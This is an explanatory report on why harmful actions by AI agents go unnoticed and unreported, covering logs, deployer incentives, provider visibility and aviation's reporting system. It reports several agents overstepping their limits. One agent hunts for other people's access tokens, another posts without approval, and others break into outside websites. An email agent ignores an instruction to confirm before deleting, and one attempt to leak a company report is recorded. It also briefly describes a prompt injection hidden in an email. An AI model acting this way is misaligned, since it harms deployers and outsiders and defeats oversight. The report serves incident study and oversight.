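If the agent's report is unreliable, a deployer can check the logs, but an agent that uses a person's password or access key usually appears in them as that person.

Browsers with built-in agents also make it hard to tell an agent's actions from a person's, because the agent acts inside accounts where the user has already logged in. Help Net Security's *Zenity expands AI security platform with incident intelligence and agentic browser protection* (2025) describes security teams as "blind to the difference between human and agent activity" in these browsers. Zenity sells a product meant to tell the two apart, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the operator of a website that receives a click from a logged-in browser often has no simple way to tell whether a person or an agent made it.

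Logs may even record an agent's actions under the name of someone who wasn't using it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings and files for other access tokens. Anthropic's auto mode is designed to block this. Without such a block, if an agent found and used a colleague's token, the log would point to the colleague, who might know nothing about the task.

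An agent's role in an incident can also be hard to notice when a person takes the harmful step on its advice. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list kept by a software vendor, reports that an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. A log of the harmful step would lead to the second employee, who had made an apparently ordinary mistake. To find the agent's role, somebody would have to ask why the employee took that step.

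Meta did trace its incident, but when an organisation blames the wrong person and closes the matter, it records the event as human error, and no incident list will include it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a developer who accidentally deletes a table might blame the agent. Organisations also can't attribute harm to an agent they don't know about. In the ServiceNow poll, 24% of the security teams had found unregistered agents in live use, and only 31% could monitor their agents in real time, according to ITPro.

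### Serious harm doesn't always show itself

Deployers can miss even serious harm if everything keeps working after the agent causes it. They will notice a deleted database because it stops the business from working.

A wrong change to a program or a record may cause no visible fault. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes an AI model that changed a single word, "break", to "continue" while moving code from one file to another. In a loop, which repeats the same steps, "break" ends the repetition and "continue" starts the next round. People found the error because the program got stuck in an endless loop and crashed the system.

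The same swap could easily have caused no crash. Suppose the online shop's checkout goes through a list of discounts, applies the first one that fits and stops. If "continue" replaced "break", it would apply every discount that fits. Orders would go through normally and customers would have no reason to complain. The shop would lose a little money on many sales until somebody compared the accounts with the price list. By then, months of later changes might make the cause hard to find.

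Leaks can be even harder to notice, because copying data leaves the original in place. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had gone through, the employee would still have had the report, and the company might not have noticed the leak until a stranger used the information.

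Leaks are among the easiest harms to miss, and they can also be worse than deletions. When Anthropic graded the harm in its flagged sessions from 0 to 10, its example of a 10 was leaking a company's entire source code, while deleting rows from a live database was a 7. A company can often restore deleted rows from a backup, but it can't undo a leak.

When an agent harms an outsider, someone may notice quickly without the deployer ever knowing. A customer whose address leaked from the shop might get a flood of scam messages and have no reason to connect them with the shop, let alone with its agent. Even very capable deployers can learn of such harm late. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Likewise, the false tip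 to the Philadelphia police had no effect on Anthropic's own systems that would have prompted anyone to look.

### How the incidents in Manifold's ledger came to light

Manifold Security's ledger of 59 public incidents gives a rough picture of how people discover harmful agent actions. As a security vendor, Manifold benefits if buyers worry about undetected failures, but the entries come from public disclosures that others can check.

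| How the incident came to light | Incidents | Share of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard caught it | 11 | 19% |
| Someone found it in a later review | 18 | 31% |
| Visible damage revealed it | 16 | 27% |
| An outsider reported it | 8 | 14% |
| The disclosure doesn't say | 6 | 10% |

In 18 of the 59 cases, someone other than the deployer noticed the harm first. That is more than the eight outside reports, which makes sense if some victims came across visible damage before the deployer did. Fewer than one in five discoveries came from safeguards.

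The ledger contains only incidents that somebody detected. The table shows that safeguards and reviews together found 29 of those 59 incidents, nearly half, but this is limited reassurance because it leaves out the failures nobody noticed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their registry, where even multiple reports of the same event can't show how many other events nobody found.

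Unnoticed failures also distort the picture of how people discover harm, because they are missing from incident records. Suppose that agents cause 100 deletions and 100 leaks, and that people notice and record 90 of the deletions and 10 of the leaks. The record would contain 100 incidents, 90 of them deletions. It would omit half of the failures, and a reader might wrongly conclude that agent harm is nearly always obvious.

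Later review is probably also overrepresented, because many public cases come from laboratories whose staff read transcripts. If the online shop's agent leaked a customer list, the shop would most likely find out only from visible damage or a complaint.

The ledger's median delay of 70 days, which combines the time people took to notice an incident with the time they took to go public, is also likely to be too low. The incidents IT Brew describes span only about 15 months, which leaves little time for slow discoveries. A leak from August 2026 that takes a year to surface could not enter the ledger or count toward the median until August 2027.

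## Why do deployers who notice a failure not report it?

Suppose the developer at the online shop finds the orders missing and works out from the logs that the agent deleted them. The shop now knows enough to warn other people, but it may well keep quiet because a report would cost it money and mostly benefit strangers.

### What a report is worth

A report to the provider might bring the shop some help, such as advice on restoring the data. Let that help be worth £1,000. Preparing the report takes £2,000 of staff time, since somebody has to reconstruct what happened and remove customers' details from the logs. Reporting also adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the shop has to pay £200,000 in compensation and legal fees. With these invented figures, the report's value to the shop is:

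£1,000 − £2,000 − (0.05 × £200,000) = −£11,000

The same report might be worth £100,000 to everyone else, if it saved 1,000 other shops £100 each. Two founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, argue in SC Media that an incident at one company can affect many others because companies run agents on similar models and connect them to similar systems. The other shops could cover the reporting shop's loss by paying £11 each, but nobody collects that money. Reporting also costs society less than it costs the shop, because the compensation the shop pays goes to the customers who were harmed.

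Legal protection alone wouldn't persuade the shop to report the failure. Even with no risk of liability, it would lose £1,000 by reporting, because the staff time costs more than the help is worth. Reporting would also have to take less time or bring better help.

Liability grows with the harm to outsiders, so deployers may have the most reason to hide the failures that outsiders most need to hear about. A shop that loses a test database has almost no liability to fear, while a clinic whose agent emails patients' records to a stranger has plenty.

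### Liability and lost customers

Fear of liability is the best-documented motive, though most of the evidence comes from outside AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. They note that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting.

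A report is written evidence. If the shop reports that the agent had a live key and nobody checked its commands, a customer's lawyer would want to see the report. Wei and Heim say policymakers should settle, among other questions, whether opponents in court can obtain incident reports. Until policymakers do, a small shop would have to pay for legal advice just to learn how risky a report is.

Fear of being sued can also lead firms to record fewer failures. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation in case somebody uses it against them in a lawsuit. A shop that stops keeping detailed agent logs for this reason will also notice fewer failures and trace fewer of them, so the chance of a report falls at several steps.

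Fear of losing customers is harder to document as a reason for not reporting. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that companies worry more about admitting AI failures than other failures because AI attracts so much scrutiny and hype. The paper extrapolates from findings in other fields and describes the barriers specific to AI as "underexplored".

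The most direct figure for AI comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. In its 2026 threat report, 53% of respondents admitted they had withheld reports of breaches for fear of backlash, while 85% supported mandatory disclosure. These answers are compatible, although HiddenLayer calls them hypocritical. A company that would lose customers by disclosing alone may be willing to disclose if its competitors have to do the same.

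HiddenLayer's figure shows that fear of backlash exists, but it doesn't measure how many agent failures go unreported because of it. The figure covers security breaches, so it excludes cases like the shop's, where the agent deleted the orders without any attacker.

Companies' filings to investors give some indirect support for the idea that private costs drive disclosure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US stock market filings of the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which can hurt the company directly, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

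Companies that had only deployed an AI system were also less likely to have disclosed the type of risk before an incident. They had done so for 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied a system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which would explain the gap without secrecy. Neither this study nor Chincholikar and Chawla's study of such filings measures how often incidents involving agents are reported.

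### A useful report gives away a lot

Investigators need detail to understand an agent failure, and much of that detail is confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list includes every message between the user and the agent, the model's reasoning, all the data it read or changed, and the access tokens it used. At the shop, those records would include customers' addresses, suppliers' prices and information that would help an attacker break into the database.

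A deployer could keep all of this information and disclose only part of it, but the experts could not say how much is safe to disclose. An attacker might even cause an incident at a company that has to report, to get confidential information into the report. Publishing only totals would help, though a competitor might still work out details of another company's incident by submitting carefully designed reports.

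Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories. The categories have to be narrow enough to be informative but broad enough not to identify anyone. If only one small retailer in a region reports that its agent deleted a database, a form with no names could still identify it.

The 23 experts' concerns are informed judgement, not measurements of what deployers do. Pustozerova and colleagues write that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to underreporting, but their example is the Biological Weapons Convention. They also focus on agents that attackers have compromised, although a report on an agent that failed without being attacked would reveal much the same information.

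### Unlocking makes the failure look like the deployer's fault

If an agent with default settings deletes a shop's orders, the shop can complain about a faulty product. But if the shop gave the agent a live key and turned off the approval prompts, the obvious reply is that the shop chose the settings that let the mistake reach its customers, even if the provider's software was also faulty.

An honest report would have to include the settings the deployer chose. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to state both how much autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent actually had at the time. Investigators need this information to tell a dangerous model from a dangerous configuration, but a deployer who provides it is in effect admitting fault.

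Reporting a failure could also have contractual consequences. If the provider's terms require human review for certain uses, a deployer who removed that review would be reporting its own breach. It might lose its account or a claim for compensation. Even without a breach, the provider could restrict the permission the deployer had unlocked.

Inside a company, the person who must first report a failure is often the one who changed the setting. The developer may have turned off the prompts without asking a manager. Reporting the deletion puts that developer's job at risk, while the benefits go to the company and to strangers. The best realistic outcome for the developer may be that the manager turns the prompts back on, which would affect someone who relies heavily on unattended agents more than an occasional user.

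This account of blame is plausible, but it is conjecture. Researchers could test it with an anonymous survey that asked deployers about their settings, their last failure and whether they told anyone outside. The survey might even find that people who unlock agents are more likely to tell others about failures, because they tend to be enthusiasts who like swapping stories online.

### Nobody to tell, and no reason to think it is news

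A shop that wants to report a failure may not know whom to tell, because the failure might concern the provider, the maker of the database tool, a regulator or other users. According to Wei and Heim, not every model developer has a channel for users to report harm, and the forms that exist don't always ask what happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found no secure, standard system for reporting AI incidents that involve sensitive data.

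Legal duties to report exist in a few places, but most deployers still have no obvious body to report to. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fall outside any incident reporting framework. The public AI Incident Database accepts submissions, but Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society. The database offers the shop no help with its missing orders, so the first term in the calculation falls from £1,000 to zero.

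Responsibility is less clear when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes failures that arise between agents and that no single organisation's controls can address. It also warns that organisations sharing an environment may have misaligned incentives.

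Reid and colleagues write about governing agents in general, but their point plausibly extends to reporting. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent somehow agree on 10,000 phone cases when the shop wanted 1,000. Each company has only its own logs, so each can reasonably suspect the other's agent, and whichever reports first risks appearing to accept the blame. They may prefer to split the cost and not report the incident.

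A deployer may also assume that the provider already knows about the fault, though this too is conjecture for agents. A developer who searches X and finds ten screenshots of similar deletions may see little reason to spend an afternoon writing another report. Yet that report could be the most useful one if it includes the settings, which public records usually leave out.

### How often victims of cyberattacks stay silent

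Nobody has measured how many deployers notice an agent failure and choose not to report it. The closest comparison is cybersecurity, where investigators occasionally identify victims without relying on reports.

The best example comes from the victims of Hive, a ransomware group that locked organisations' files and demanded payment to unlock them. In a seven-month operation, FBI agents infiltrated the group, took its decryption keys and gave them to hundreds of victims. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, put the share of victims who had contacted law enforcement about a possible problem in those months at just 20%.

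Ransomware victims almost always notice the attack, because the attackers tell them about it and ask for money. Very few cases are therefore lost at the earlier steps of the reporting chain, so the 20% is a rough estimate of how often victims take the last step, telling an outsider.

The Hive victims also had more to gain from reporting than they could have known. The operation saved victims from paying more than $130 million, according to *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push* (Kochman, 2023), but officials revealed it only in January 2023. A victim who expected no help from the police would not have considered that reporting could bring a free decryption key. Deployers might similarly underestimate how much a provider could help them. Replit's staff might have told Jason Lemkin that his database was recoverable if he had sent them a quick message.

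Surveys of businesses also find low reporting rates. In Canada, 10% of businesses affected by a cyber incident in 2017 reported it to the police, and 12% in 2019, according to Statistics Canada (2020). In the UK government's 2025 survey, fewer than 40% of respondents had reported breaches outside their organisation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Much of the difference may be because the British figure includes reports to any outsider, not only the police. Both figures will also include minor incidents that hardly needed reporting.

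None of these figures measures how often deployers report agent failures. A deployer whose unlocked agent deletes customers' orders may be even less willing to go public than a ransomware victim, because the deployer looks more like the culprit than the victim of a crime. But complaining to a software supplier is more ordinary than calling the police, so providers may hear about a larger share of agent failures than the public does.

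Wei and Heim also describe a gap in some US states' breach notification laws, which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Forgetfulness and the lack of anyone to report to do not easily explain this, because the companies already had a system for reporting other breaches.

### Deployers who went public

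If deployers stay quiet because reporting has personal downsides, those who do go public should have unusually small downsides or unusually good reasons. A useful test is the case of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend.

On 23 February 2026, Yue posted on X that OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, had begun deleting her email. She had come to trust it after it worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

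The post was embarrassing. Fortune (2026) wrote that for one day Yue became the most talked-about person at Meta "for being caught out". But she had little else to lose. The emails were her own, so there were no customers to compensate. OpenClaw is open source, so it would be hard for anyone to take the software away from her. And she works on agents that ignore instructions, so a failure of her own gave her something relevant to discuss. Yue didn't give these as her reasons for posting; they are inferred from her situation.

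Yue also got help diagnosing the failure. One user suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, and she replied that she had already deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she suspected her real inbox was so large that it triggered "context compaction", in which the software compresses a long session to make room for more and can lose an instruction.

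Other people benefited too. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a reader who decided to use AI only under supervision for now. But a post on X is a poor substitute for a proper report. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says, in a summary labelled as AI-generated, that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it reportedly tried to. So two of the main public records disagree about whether the agent did any damage, even though the user described the event herself.

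Lemkin's circumstances were similar. The project he lost was his own, and he could blame Replit for the failure. He was already posting on X every day about his work. Replit's chief executive responded publicly to his complaints, and the company changed its product. Few small deployers could expect that much attention.

OpenAI's disclosure is harder to explain this way, because its agents had broken into another company and the potential liability was large. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI could not count on the cause staying secret.

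Silence therefore also has an expected cost, which the shop left out of its calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the deletion comes to light anyway, and that having hidden it would then cost the shop an extra £150,000 in penalties and lost business. The expected cost of silence is now £15,000, compared with £11,000 for reporting, so the shop does better by reporting.

These three cases can't prove the theory, because one can easily find a plausible benefit for anyone who has gone public. A fair test would compare them with similar cases that deployers kept quiet about, but those are hard to find. If the theory is right, public cases will mostly involve people who harmed only themselves or companies that expected someone to find out. If the shop's agent leaks customers' addresses and nobody is likely to trace the leak, the shop risks very little by saying nothing.

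## What can the model's provider see, and what do its logs miss?

If the shop doesn't report the deleted orders, the model's provider may not notice them either. The provider receives a lot of information because the agent's commands came from a model on its servers. But it often can't tell a disaster from routine work, and it may delete its records before anyone asks for them.

### One deletion and four sets of records

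Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to clear out old test orders. The agent software on the developer's laptop sends the provider a request containing the instruction, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The model returns a proposed command, which would delete every row in a table called "orders". The model has no direct access to the database. The agent software checks the proposal against the developer's settings, then either runs the command or asks for approval first.

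The provider's servers hold the request and the reply until the provider deletes them. The agent software can record more, such as whether the developer clicked "approve" or a standing rule allowed the command. The laptop holds the settings and the database key. The database the agent acted on may log the time, the account and the command. The shop needs the database and its backups to find out which orders are gone.

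Someone at the provider who reads the proposed command can't tell whether the developer authorised it. The instruction "Clear out old test orders" might cover the whole table in a test database and almost nothing in the live one, and both tables may have the same name. The next request will often contain the result, because the agent software passes it back to the model. But the provider can't tell from a message that the database deleted 4,000 rows whether they were real orders. Unless the conversation mentions a backup, the provider also can't know whether the shop lost the orders permanently or the developer could restore them in ten minutes.

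Anthropic described the same problem with customers' agents in its study of agent autonomy. It said it couldn't determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place, and it believed that many apparent thefts of data were security tests. A provider that treated every alarming command as an incident would therefore report many events that harmed nobody, and it would still miss harmful commands that look routine.

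When an agent harms an outsider, the outsider's records can be more useful than the provider's. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

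Fortune (2026) describes a similar discovery on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The page showed that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests included a user's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data, so anyone who opened the page could read both.

Such records can show that an agent acted without showing why. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) bases its analysis of that year's incidents on this distinction. The records may not even show whose agent it was. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found unusual activity on several US government websites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. These researchers could investigate only because the pages were public, whereas nobody outside the shop can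 browse its database log.

### How the provider's view depends on the arrangement

How much a provider can see depends mainly on who makes the agent software, where the model runs and what data the contract lets the provider keep. The table shows what the provider can usually see in four arrangements, though a contract can change this in any of them.

| Arrangement | What the provider can usually see | What it usually can't see |
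|---|---|---|
| The provider's own agent product | Whole sessions, including how the user supervised the agent | Whether a backup exists, or damage that appears after the session |
| A customer's agent built on the provider's interface | Individual requests and replies, until the provider deletes them | Which requests belong to the same task, and any checks the customer makes afterwards |
| Access through a cloud reseller, or with no data retention | Little or nothing after the model has replied, apart from any automatic safety warnings | The conversation that an investigator would want to read |
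| A model on the deployer's own hardware | Only what the deployer chooses to send | Everything else |

Anthropic makes both the model and the agent software for Claude Code, so it can follow the agent's work from start to finish. This lets it measure things like how often users interrupt the agent, which can't be seen in any single request. Its June 2026 study of Claude Code drew on records of roughly 235,000 people.

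Anthropic says it has limited visibility into the design of agents that customers build themselves, and "no reliable way" to connect their separate requests into sessions. A request usually includes the earlier conversation, which helps in judging a single action. But a customer's software might shorten the conversation, divide the work among several agents or send some steps to another company's model. Anthropic would then see only part of the activity and might not know that anything was missing.

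Missing context can hide failures that are visible only across several steps. OpenAI's post on zero data retention gives the example of a system that continues to act after someone tells it to stop. If the shop's developer typed "stop", the software later dropped that message while shortening the conversation, and the agent then deleted the orders, the last request would look like an ordinary deletion. Summer Yue suspected that her agent had lost an instruction in a similar way.

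Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider discards the content of each request once it has processed it. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that its staff can't review these customers' content. If the shop had such an agreement and reported the deletion the next morning, OpenAI would have no conversation to examine.

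In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that aims to detect risky activity while preserving zero retention. It could help OpenAI notice a dangerous pattern as it happens, but an automatic warning wouldn't help much in reconstructing a failure if nobody at OpenAI can read what led to it. By contrast, OpenAI says some recent advanced models have been available only to customers who let the provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring.

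Deployers can buy access to a model through a cloud reseller instead of directly from the provider. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, has stated that the model makers have no access to customers' prompts or the models' replies. If a shop that bought its model this way complained to the model's maker, the maker would have no record of the prompts or replies to check.

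If the shop downloads a model and runs it on its own computer, the company that released the model receives nothing. A provider does receive the requests when a user runs only the agent software locally, for example by installing OpenClaw at home and connecting it to a model on the provider's servers. OpenClaw's settings and session files still stay on the user's computer.

### OpenAI's search through its own logs

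Even a provider with complete logs may not know what its agents did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to search the logs of its own agents in training and testing. The search should have been unusually easy, because OpenAI had set the tasks itself and didn't need a customer's permission to read the logs.

The logs come to about 50 petabytes. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI estimates one person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text. OpenAI is instead working back through the logs month by month with about 7,000 specialised chips, which costs more than half a million dollars a day.

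The search starts broadly, and AI systems narrow the results in three passes before human investigators look at each remaining case. Each pass saves investigators time but could discard a real incident. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often this happens, because no investigator reads the discarded cases.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. OpenAI says it notifies when in doubt and that a notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent reached private information, so not every notice represents a confirmed break-in. One month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, though it expected to find more cases.

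The search took time to uncover even serious events. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed four Australian government websites in ways OpenAI says were unauthorised. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, at least six weeks later, and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. On 25 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done.

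A provider would find it harder to search for failures at its customers. OpenAI's notification criteria cover agents that get past an outsider's controls or disrupt an outsider's service. The shop's deletion would meet neither criterion, because the agent used a key the developer had given it and the database executed the command as written. To find this kind of failure, the provider would have to compare each action with what the customer wanted, which it often doesn't know.

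The provider might also delete its logs before it learns of an incident. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. When an agent deletes something by accident, the customer normally hasn't misused it, so the shorter period would probably apply. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the June records by the time it found the Australian cases.

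### What an investigator would need

Suppose the shop does report the deletion, and an investigator wants to know why it happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan describe three groups of records the investigator would need.

Activity logs cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the user's instructions, web pages the agent read, the actions it took and any reasoning the model wrote out. The written reasoning can reveal a false assumption, such as that the live database was a test copy, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues want logs for each component, so that an investigator can tell whether the model proposed a bad command or the agent software corrupted a good one.

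System documentation includes the exact version of the model, its settings and a history of recent changes. If the agent started making the mistake the day after an update, an investigator with the change history would know to check that update. In serious cases, the investigator may also need access to the model and the surrounding software to try to reproduce the failure.

Information about tools covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after. In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made it unusable by changing its system. The provider might have a copy of every command the agent issued, but an investigator would still need to know how the user had set up the computer beforehand.

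In the shop's case, no single company holds all three groups of records. The provider has the documentation for its model and perhaps some of the logs. The shop has the permissions and the key, and the company that hosts its database may have the backups. Ezell and colleagues note that users may be the only ones who know some details, including which accounts they gave the agent and what other software they had installed. They suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details, in advance or when something goes wrong.

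A deployer's report can also help the provider find the relevant logs. For example, people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation's ID, which OpenAI can use to look up the matching logs. Without such a report, the provider may have good evidence of a failure and never look at it.

Public notices about a flaw can omit the records needed to explain it. In 2025, researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described it. But Ezell and colleagues could not determine why the model had obeyed the email or whether the fix was adequate, because the notices included neither the activity logs nor the details of Copilot's defences.

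### Privacy, trade secrets and a partial answer

Providers could keep more records for longer, but they would then be storing the confidential details that make deployers reluctant to report. The shop's customers never agreed to send their addresses to an AI company, and most of them wouldn't benefit from an investigation.

Removing names reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting services, where anyone with the link could open them. According to Mediafax, OpenAI said it had already separated the images from users' accounts and passed them through a privacy filter. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI declined to tell Seetharaman and colleagues whether the images identified real people.

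Companies also worry that a provider may collect records for one purpose and later use them for another. OpenAI's terms for European users let it monitor content on its platforms to prevent misuse and protect security. OpenAI doesn't train models on business customers' data by default, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, but individual users have had less certainty.

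By the end of October 2026, OpenAI had told some cybersecurity specialists that from 29 November it would train its models on their sessions, even if they had turned training off. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the change applied to personal accounts using Daybreak Blue, an access level for defensive security work. Those sessions can contain clients' code and unfixed software flaws. OpenAI said one aim was to strengthen safeguards against misuse. After complaints, it reportedly promised a way to opt out.

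This dispute was about training and didn't affect business accounts, so it isn't direct evidence against keeping incident logs. But a deployer who has seen a provider change its terms would have some reason to doubt a promise to use the shop's logs only for safety.

Providers can partly answer these objections by having software analyse conversations and show people only the combined results. Anthropic studied agent autonomy this way. The system grouped similar actions so that Anthropic's researchers could see how common each type was, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data.

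In a pilot of a system called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic also ran analyses for outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, using about 250,000 conversations for each group. METR's sample came from Claude Code. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions before the analysis of Claude users' data began.

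Anthropic excluded data from Team and Enterprise accounts and from customers who build on its API from the pilot. Businesses tend to use these arrangements, so the pilot could reveal a good deal about individuals using Claude Code but very little about companies' own agents.

Privacy protection can also hide rare failures. In its autonomy study, Anthropic automatically excluded any group of actions that came from too few customers, to avoid identifying anyone. If agents at only three shops had deleted live orders, that group could be missing from the results. A combined analysis could still show that deletions were becoming more common overall, but not what had happened to the online shop's orders.

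Investigating an individual case requires the original records, so somebody has to keep them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers store complete logs for a limited period, extend that period if an investigation is needed, and keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. The shop could store its own logs this way without sending them to the provider. That would protect customers' addresses, but it would leave the evidence with the party that may have the most to lose from it.

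### Car makers that see more crashes report more crashes

Cars with driver-assistance systems show how much public crash figures can depend on what a company can observe of its own products. These systems steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which such a system was in use within 30 seconds of impact.

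NHTSA's first summary, from June 2022, contained 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, or 70%. NHTSA had not adjusted the figures for how many cars each manufacturer had on the road or how far people drove with the system on, so they don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous.

Manufacturers also differed in how they learned of crashes. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically. NHTSA warned that other cars might record or transmit much less, and that a manufacturer might not know about a crash unless the owner reported it. A company that received little data from its cars could therefore report very few crashes while complying fully with the rules.

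Even Tesla missed many crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it found that the company largely received data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes US police record. That figure covers all makes of car, so it isn't Tesla's reporting rate, but it suggests that automatic reporting can miss most minor crashes.

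The same effect could distort comparisons between AI providers. Suppose two providers each have agents that cause a total of 1,000 failures over the same amount of work. The first sells its own agent product and finds 200 of the failures in its logs. The second sells mainly through cloud resellers and learns of only 20. If both publish everything they know, the first will look ten times as dangerous. It will also have less reason to improve its monitoring, unless readers know how each company collected its figures.

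Car crashes are easier to check independently than incidents involving agents. A serious crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report, which a regulator can compare with the manufacturer's figures. If the shop's agent leaks a customer list, the only trace may be in logs that the provider has deleted and the shop has never read.

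## What does aviation's voluntary reporting show?

In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to that crash.

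ASRS has collected more than 2.3 million voluntary reports since 15 April 1976. Its history shows how to get people to report their own mistakes, but also that even a large number of reports can reveal little about how often mistakes happen.

### How NASA handles a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The report can describe a hazard as well as something that went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the system, but the reports go instead to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots.

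The FAA started the programme itself in 1975. It then decided that it would receive more information if NASA handled the raw reports, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the rules. NASA says ASRS staff can't have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved and later destroys the original report. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

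If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can send an alert to whoever can fix it. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA can't order such changes. It also can't say how many accidents the system has prevented, though it says ASRS reports contributed to several safety rules.

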